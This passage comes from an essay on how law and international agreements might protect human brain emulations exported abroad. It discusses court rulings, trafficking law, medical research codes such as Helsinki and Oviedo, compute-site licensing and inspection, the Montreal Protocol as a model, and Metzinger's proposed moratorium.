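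The US Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) ended this line of cases in June. Members of the Falun Gong religious movement said Cisco had built surveillance technology that helped China find and persecute them. Six justices held that courts may not create new rights to sue under the statute, because that power belongs to Congress and such suits interfere with foreign policy. *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the ruling shuts out "virtually every future litigant" with a claim of this kind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* criticises the majority for suggesting that the political branches or international bodies might provide a remedy instead.

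The Court also narrowed the Torture Victim Protection Act, which lets some victims sue their torturers, by holding that it does not cover those who only help. This is a serious gap for emulations, because a laboratory in the host country would need thousands of high-end chips and probably foreign engineers, and the suppliers would be the easiest defendants to reach.

In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum Co* (2013), Justice Breyer and three other US Supreme Court justices agreed with the majority's result but not its reasoning. They would have allowed suits when the wrong happened on American soil, when the defendant was American, or when an important national interest was at stake, such as not giving refuge to torturers. Under this test, the copy could have sued an American developer. Congress could still adopt the test by statute.

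Ordinary injury law remains an option. Some of the Kano families also sued under Connecticut law, because Pfizer had planned the trial there. The district court held that Nigerian law applied and barred the claim, but the Second Circuit told it to reconsider. The copy would face a worse version of this obstacle, because courts often apply the law of the place where the injury happened, and under the host country's law nobody would have been injured.

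### Piracy as kidnapping

Prosecutors could avoid that problem if copying a person without permission were itself a crime. Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating digital minds can be "tantamount to kidnapping and human trafficking".

From the copy's point of view, the move is exactly like a kidnapping. He remembers agreeing to live in one place and wakes in another, where a stranger controls what he sees and can switch him off. But a kidnapping usually leaves someone missing. Here the original Acevedo is still at home, so no relative calls the police, and he may never learn that the copy exists.

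Trafficking fits better than kidnapping because it covers transporting or receiving a person in order to exploit them, and nobody has to go missing. Its jurisdiction rules are also stronger. Since 2008, American prosecutors have been able to charge someone with trafficking or forced labour committed abroad if the suspect is an American national or resident, or is present in the United States. The victim doesn't have to sue. If the law counted emulations as persons, an engineer who had received the stolen copy could be arrested during a layover in the United States.

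A government might also have a selfish reason to pursue such cases. Bostrom and Shulman note that much of a state's wealth could one day consist of its digital minds' skills, and that a single theft could take them. They conclude that society must be able to govern any hardware capable of running a mind, including privately owned computers, and may need something like child protection services for the minds running on it. Doing this across borders would take a treaty.

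The host's own courts won't free a person they consider software, but they may well punish the theft of that software. In the television comedy *Upload*, dying people become data and code, which a company can edit, slow down or delete depending on the customer's plan. Marinotti and Lubin (2021) discuss the series as a problem of copyright, contract and human rights law together. If Acevedo had a contract giving him the rights to his scan, he could ask a host court to enforce those rights, as a film studio would. Copyright protection is doubtful, since a scan records a brain without an author's creative choices. The usual remedy for pirated files is also to destroy them, which the home country's law would treat as killing the victim.

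### Preventing export or punishing it

Italy has tried punishing its citizens for what they do abroad. It banned surrogacy at home in 2004, and couples went to countries that allowed it. A law passed in October 2024 extended the ban to Italians who use surrogacy anywhere, with up to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million. The authorities are likely to find out, because the parents come home with a baby and ask an official to register the birth. A developer that experiments on a copy abroad may be harder to catch, because it may bring home only a list of the alterations that worked.

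Germany's experience shows a drawback of such laws. Its Stem Cell Act of 2002 restricted research to cell lines that already existed, with penalties of up to three years in prison. German criminal law also covers a person in Germany who assists with an act abroad, even if the act is legal where it takes place. Scientists therefore feared prosecution for helping foreign colleagues with newer cell lines. The country's main research funder complained that this was isolating them, and in 2008 parliament limited the Act to cells located in Germany. Fear of prosecution may be one reason American stem cell scientists wrote so few papers with colleagues in restrictive countries.

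The German law probably deterred some harmless collaboration, and a law on emulations could do the same. A scientist might refuse to advise a well-run foreign laboratory in case one of its experiments later turned out to be illegal at home. Limiting the offence to work on copies exported without a licence would avoid much of this.

Preventing export matters more for emulations than for stem cells, because anyone who has one copy can make any number of others. But prevention has to succeed every time. If guards stop nine attempts in ten and thieves make ten attempts, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Punishment can reduce the number of attempts, but it doesn't help a copy already abroad.

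Unlike cells, emulations have a right to leave if they are persons, and a country that banned their export for their own protection would be imprisoning them. A licensing official would have to ask the emulation in private whether it wanted to go, and the developer should have no control over that conversation or over the copy that answers.

### Competing protectors

So far the protector has been a government, but the philosopher Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, doubts that a single authority would protect emulations well. He defines one person as extremely vulnerable to another if the first needs something to flourish, can get it only from the second, and the second may withhold it at will. An emulation depends on its developer in this way for its whole existence. Vulnerability falls as the number of independent providers rises.

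Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, on condition that one man will always control a device that can change the child's mood and intelligence or kill it. Accepting would be fine if everyone were perfectly just, but monstrous if people were sadists. Real people are mostly self-interested, so he concludes that institutions must make it in people's interest to protect emulations.

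He thinks the usual institutions do this badly. Licensing boards can fall under the influence of the people they license. Studies have found that child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and there is little solid evidence that ethics boards protect research subjects. Voters could in principle correct these failures, but most know little about policy and might not care about emulations.

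He proposes a market instead, in which emulations that earn money could pay private agencies to protect them, and switch agencies if the service was poor. Each agency would watch for mistreated emulations, because every one is a potential customer. Emulations might also choose their citizenship freely, so that countries competed for their taxes. He suggests that agencies would have a motive to invent ways of finding secret laboratories, perhaps by monitoring energy use.

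Somerset's case supports Chomanski, since Somerset was safe because England and Virginia had different laws. Under a single authority that accepted slavery everywhere, he would have had nowhere to go. But his freedom also depended on being able to walk away from Stewart, and a copied emulation can't walk away from its owner. The exported Acevedo earns nothing for himself, can't sign a contract in a country where he is property, and may have no connection to the outside. Only his owner can provide what he needs, so he is extremely vulnerable by Chomanski's own definition, however many agencies compete elsewhere.

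Competition between countries could even make the emulated person's position worse. Developers can move more easily than their emulations and may pay more tax, so countries may weaken protections to attract developers. Competition protects emulations only if the emulations choose where to live.

Chomanski suggests that a person who survives the scan as an emulation could sign up with an agency beforehand. The contract could cover every future copy. The agency would then have a client in the host country and a reason to look for him, but no power to free him. It might offer to buy his freedom, as abolitionists sometimes did for slaves, but the seller of an emulation, unlike a slaveholder, could keep a copy of the file. The payment would also show that stealing emulations is profitable.

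Another of his proposals suits the copy better. Animal emulations couldn't hire an agency either, so he would let other people sue on their behalf and keep part of any damages, with safeguards against people who profit from abuse. The home country could allow such suits for copies held abroad. An agency, or the Acevedo who stayed behind, could then sue the developer that let the copy be taken abroad and collect from whatever it still owned at home. Developers would have a financial reason to guard their files, and their insurers would probably insist that they do.

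## International research rules as a model for binding limits

One country's law can do little to protect a copy of an emulation after a developer sells it abroad, so emulations would need rules that many countries enforce. Medical research has had international rules since the 1940s. These rules were written with patients in mind, but they show why companies and scientists follow standards from other countries. Usually they would otherwise lose something, such as the chance to sell a drug.

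| Instrument | Who has to follow it | What someone who ignores it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of Helsinki (revised 2024) | doctors, as a professional duty | publication, sometimes a medical licence |
| Good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3) (2025) | companies that want a drug approved | the use of the trial's data |
| EU clinical trials regulation (2014) | companies applying to run trials in the EU | the use of data from foreign trials below its standard |
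| TRUST Code (2018) | researchers with EU money | the grant |
| Oviedo Convention (1997) | about 30 European states | whatever each state's law provides |
| WHO framework on genome editing (2021) | nobody | nothing directly |
| UNESCO recommendation on neurotechnology (2025) | member states, which report on progress | nothing directly |

### Rules backed by the drug market

Drug companies mostly follow E6, a standard on good clinical practice from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which the drug regulators and industry associations of the United States, the European Union and Japan founded. ICH's members endorsed the latest version in December 2024. According to the European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*, the main parts took effect in the EU in July 2025, and an annex on newer trial designs follows in January 2027.

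The FDA issued the same text in September 2025, but its notice in the Federal Register (2025) says the guidance "is not binding on FDA or the public". The text still has force in practice because a separate American regulation allows the use of data from foreign trials only if those trials followed good clinical practice.

FDA Law Blog's *Fighting Back Against “The Constant Gardener” Perception* explains that this condition once required a foreign trial to meet the 1989 version of the Declaration of Helsinki or local law, whichever protected the subjects better. The World Medical Association, which writes the Declaration, later tightened its limits on placebos. The FDA thought this could make drugs harder to assess, so it kept to the 1989 text.

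In April 2008 the agency dropped the Declaration altogether. FDA's *Human Subject Protection* (2008) replaced it with good clinical practice, which includes approval by an independent ethics committee. The agency must also be able to check the data by inspecting the site (FDA, 2009). Health advocates complained that the change weakened ethical protections (*FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized*, 2008).

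The advocates had a point, since regulators and drug companies wrote the new standard and both want trials to go ahead. But an inspector can more easily check whether a committee approved a trial than whether the trial followed a statement of principles. The change also shows that the government controlling the market decides which version of an outside code applies. If a scientific body lowered the limit on how much emulations may suffer, a government that wanted faster results could keep the old limit.

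The EU's rule is closer to what emulations would need. *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) lets a company applying to run a trial rely on an earlier foreign trial only if that trial followed principles equivalent to its own on "the rights and safety of the subject" and the reliability of the data. The sponsor of a newer trial must also have entered it in a public register before it began. Officials may not consider data from a trial that fails either test. He Jiankui's experiment would have failed the second because he registered it after the twins were born.

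The EU does not claim any power over foreign hospitals under this rule. It only refuses to reward what they did.

### Grants, journals and licences

The TRUST project, which collected cases of ethics dumping, also wrote a code of conduct. The European Commission adopted it in August 2018, and TRUST (2018) lists more than 20 later adopters, including universities, funders and the publishers of *Nature*. According to *Global efforts are required to eradicate ethics dumping* (Chatfield, 2018), applicants for EU research money must refer to the code. San people and sex workers from Nairobi, who had been research subjects, helped write its 23 articles. People who plan to be scanned could similarly help write limits on emulation experiments, and the first emulations could revise those limits.

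The code covers only researchers from rich countries who work in poorer ones, so it would not cover a project in a rich country with large data centres. It also binds only people who want the grant. The EU's most generous grants for individual scientists are usually worth up to €2.5 million over five years. At $40,000 an hour, that would pay for about three days of running one human emulation, so enhancement experiments will probably depend on private money.

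Funders have more influence at earlier stages, because much of the mapping of fly and mouse brains depends on public grants. They could require laboratories to license their tools only to developers that accept ethical limits, which could bind even companies that never applied for a grant. The Broad Institute already forbids the use of its gene-editing patents for heritable changes in people.

The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) relies on the medical profession. It is addressed primarily to doctors, and it states that journals should not publish research that breaks its principles. The European Association of Science Editors endorses it. The Declaration covers research on people and on "identifiable human material or data", which arguably includes a brain scan. If so, it would protect the person who was scanned, but that person is dead, and it is unclear whether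 it would protect the variants.

A developer that sells results and wants no scientific credit can ignore journals, and most of its engineers will have no medical licence to lose. Licensing could still restrict the scan, because preserving the brain means ending the volunteer's life, and any country that allows this at all is likely to let only doctors do it. A medical board could strike off a doctor who prepared brains for a careless developer. But each volunteer is scanned only once, and the developer doesn't need a doctor to copy or alter the file afterwards.

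### Treaties and recommendations

The Oviedo Convention is the strictest of these instruments on paper. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in 1997. Countries that ratify it must bring their laws into line with it and punish violations. The convention bans editing genes to change a person's descendants, and it places the interests of the human being above those of science.

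About 30 of the Council of Europe's 46 members have ratified the Oviedo Convention. Britain never signed, mainly because the treaty forbids creating embryos for research, which Britain allows. Germany never signed because many Germans thought the treaty did too little for people who cannot consent to research. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia helped to draft it and could have joined, but did not.

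A treaty on emulations could lose countries on both sides in the same way. A country that regards emulations as persons might refuse to sign anything that allows experiments on them, while one that regards them as software might see no reason for a treaty. A narrow ban on the worst experiments, such as deliberately causing agony, would probably attract more countries than a complete set of research rules.

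A 2005 protocol to the Convention addresses dumping directly by requiring researchers based in member countries to follow the protocol's principles when they run projects in non-member countries. Only about a dozen countries have ratified it, and none is a major centre of drug research.

The World Health Organization set up an expert committee within weeks of He Jiankui's announcement. The committee's 2021 framework describes tools that governments could use, from criminal law to patents and grant conditions, but does not require anyone to use them. The committee also recommended a confidential way to report illegal or unsafe gene editing. That would have helped in 2018, when several foreign scientists knew of the plan but had no rules on whom to warn. Reporting could work even better for emulations. The variants would have no way to call for help, but a secret project would need many engineers,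 and any one of them could expose it.

UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It mainly concerns devices that measure or act on a living nervous system, and it asks governments to protect mental privacy and brain data. It would help a volunteer before the scan, but it probably does not cover the emulation. Members must report what they have done, but they face no penalty for doing nothing. The United States, which has more high-end chips than any other country, left the WHO in January 2026 and has given notice that it will leave UNESCO at the end of the year.

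### Closing markets to careless developers

Unlike a drug, an emulation is useful without a regulator's approval, so governments would have to require approval before anyone could sell an emulation or hire it out. To get approval, the developer would have to show how the emulation was made.

The developer could hand over a record of every variant, with the review board's decisions and each variant's present condition. An auditor could check the record by comparing the declared experiments with the computing the developer used. Running 50 variants through a 30-day test at five times human speed takes about 144 million chip-hours. If the bills show 300 million, the developer has to explain the rest.

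Small experiments would be harder to find. If the auditor accepts an error of 5%, the developer could hide about 7 million chip-hours in each cycle, enough for 1,800 one-hour tests. An audit would therefore catch long, compute-intensive cruelty more reliably than short tests that end in deletion.

A market ban also has to cover enough demand to cancel the advantage of careless methods. Suppose those methods make an emulation *k* times as valuable as a careful developer's, and the countries that refuse it account for a share *m* of world demand. The careless developer then earns *k*(1 − *m*) for every 1 that the careful developer earns. If emulations made carelessly are worth twice as much, a ban by countries with half the demand removes the advantage. If they are worth ten times as much, the ban has to cover 90% of demand.

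This helps explain why a few rich countries could impose standards on drug trials. Failing to explain the consent form to participants does not make a drug work better, so *k* is close to 1, and losing even one large market outweighs most savings. Enhancement experiments might raise *k* much further.

The developer might also keep the emulation in-house and sell only the software or chip designs that the emulation produces. Nothing in those products would show that an emulation had made them. The approval requirement would therefore have to cover companies that use emulations internally, and officials could enforce it only by inspecting the companies' computers.

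### Licensing and inspecting large computing sites

Human emulations would be hard to hide for now, because 20,000 high-end chips and their cooling draw roughly 30 megawatts, about as much as 25,000 American homes. If the world has 40 million such chips, they could fill at most 4,000 sites of the minimum size of 10,000 chips. The real number is far smaller because the biggest companies put many more chips than that in one place. Governments could require a licence for each site, with inspection as a condition.

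The licence should depend on the number of chips, not the type of program. Bradley and Saad imagine a world in which AI disasters in the 2030s lead governments to ban any system more advanced than the best model of 2030. Decades later, a company emulates a human brain without breaking the ban, because its work stays within the limits set for ordinary AI models.

Inspectors would have to see enough to find a mistreated emulation without learning the owner's secrets. Bostrom and Shulman suggest giving a digital inspector full access to a private computer. The inspector would report only whether a crime was taking place, then delete its memories of the visit. If its code were public, both sides could check what it does.

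Shulman describes joint inspection teams made up of emulations from rival states. The inspectors would work inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and each would have its own way to alert the outside world. Their messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. Ordinary AI systems could already do similar work, but rival governments would have to agree on which system to trust.

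Hiding experiments by encryption is a small worry at present, because running a program while it stays encrypted takes thousands of times as much computing, and an emulation already needs a whole data centre. An owner who refuses to unlock the machines could lose the licence.

Emulations that needed fewer chips would be a bigger problem. If a simplified human emulation ran on 100 chips, the same 40 million chips could supply 400,000 possible sites, too many for inspectors to visit. Officials would then need monitoring built into the chips, which would expose a great deal of private computing. Emulations have a claim to privacy too, since an inspector with full access could read their thoughts. Shulman warned that governments could use the same methods to enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

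### Trade penalties on countries that stay out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, made it expensive to stay out. Members soon stopped buying the chemicals from non-members, and later stopped selling to them. A non-member could avoid these trade restrictions by showing that it met the limits. From 1990, richer members also paid into a fund that helped poorer ones stop using the chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every country did.

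For emulations, the obvious goods to withhold are advanced chips. A few companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States dominate their production, so an agreement among those countries' governments could make large numbers hard to obtain elsewhere. American export controls on China suggest that this would work only partly. They have made the best chips scarcer and more expensive there, but smugglers get some through, and China has put more money into making its own.

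Members could also copy the fund but share knowledge instead of money. If every licensed developer shared the alterations that worked, joining would give a country more of them than it could easily find by itself. Sharing would help least with alterations that work on only one emulation.

The ozone treaty had advantages that an emulation treaty would lack. Chemical companies had substitutes at a modest price, and ozone loss threatened people in every country, so every government had a reason to join. The harm from enhancement experiments falls mainly on the variants, so a government that does not care about them lacks that reason.

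The Protocol's members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a banned solvent. In 1993 they decided this was impractical. Work done by a cruelly enhanced emulation would raise the same difficulty, so trade penalties would have to apply to a country's chips or its trade in general.

### Metzinger's moratorium and his critics

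In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks doing so. If human emulations are conscious, the ban would forbid making them as well as experimenting on them.

He starts from the principle that nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons. Conscious software could increase suffering enormously because people can copy it, and the increase might be irreversible. Nobody can calculate this risk without a good theory of consciousness and suffering, which we lack, so he concludes that it is wrong to take it. Research on suffering would continue during the ban, and its findings could end the ban early or extend it past 2050.

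Metzinger proposes four conditions that a system must meet in order to suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself.
- It can have states that it wants to end.
- It cannot recognise its self-model as a model, so it experiences the bad state as inescapably its own.

In his view, a system that lacks any one of these conditions cannot suffer, so engineers might one day build conscious machines that cannot suffer. This would hardly help an emulation developer, because an ordinary person meets all four conditions, and an emulation without a sense of self would no longer be an emulation of that person.

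Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, calls Metzinger's argument for a moratorium unsound. He says that people suffer but conscious machines do not exist, and that Metzinger moves from facts about living things to claims about imaginary ones. Krzanowski calls this a category error, like saying that the number two is blue. He does not object to such speculation in philosophy, but thinks it cannot justify a ban on real research. He accepts the proposal as a general warning against uncontrolled AI development.

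This criticism has some force against a ban on all conscious machines, since nobody knows whether a very different design could feel anything. It is weaker against a ban on emulations, which are meant to copy the causes of a particular person's behaviour. That person could suffer, so it is reasonable to suspect that the copy can too. Krzanowski also attributes to Metzinger the view that any conscious system suffers, but the four conditions contradict this. And a precaution does not require proof of harm, just as engineers test the design of a bridge before it is built.

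A more practical objection is that the ban might stop only careful developers. Metzinger expects commercial pressure to lead developers to break it, because they might find that suffering makes AI systems learn faster. He has also said that it would be dishonest to assume governments will agree to such a ban in time. He sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, and says the group cut artificial consciousness from its final documents mainly because industry lobbyists feared for their marketing.

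More recently, Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, thinks the most immediate danger is that many people will wrongly believe that existing machines are conscious. He suggests, among other things, forbidding chatbots to call themselves "I". The article does not repeat his earlier call for a ban lasting until 2050. The two worries are connected, because people who have heard thousands of chatbots claim to have feelings may not believe the first emulation that really has them.

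How long the moratorium would delay emulations depends on how much AI speeds up the work. If Schons's forecast of a human emulation in the late 2040s is right, a ban until 2050 would delay a careful developer by a few years at most. If AI makes emulation possible within a few years, the ban would delay that developer by two decades, and a rival in a country outside the ban would face no competition from it during that time.

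### Whether partial agreement helps

A partial agreement can move some work abroad, as restrictions and protests in Europe helped to move some monkey research to China, and still reduce mistreatment overall. A developer that leaves usually takes its existing experiments with it. If ten developers would have mistreated 1,000 variants between them and three move abroad, about 300 variants are still mistreated and 700 are spared.

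Partial agreement does harm when a strict rule drives out developers that would have accepted a milder one. Suppose ten developers would each mistreat 100 variants without limits. If all ten accepted moderate rules that prevent 80% of the mistreatment, 200 variants would still be mistreated. Strict rules would prevent all mistreatment by the developers that stay, but if three left and dropped every limit, 300 variants would be mistreated. The strict rules are better only if fewer than two developers leave. This is a reason to start with limits that cause little delay, such as standing approvals and storage of failed variants, and to tighten them as more countries join.

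A developer can move only to a country with enough chips, so which countries agree to limits matters more than how many do. The United States and China have most of the world's high-end chips. An agreement between those two would leave careless developers with few places to go, and it would protect more emulations than an agreement among a hundred other countries.

A country that joins early also risks that no others will follow. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by not taking effect until at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's use of the chemicals, had ratified it. A treaty on emulations could set a similar threshold for chips, so that no country would have to slow its own developers until most of their possible rivals were bound as well. The treaty would not protect emulations while governments waited for one another, so a country that already had careful developers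 should keep its own limits in force until the treaty took effect.
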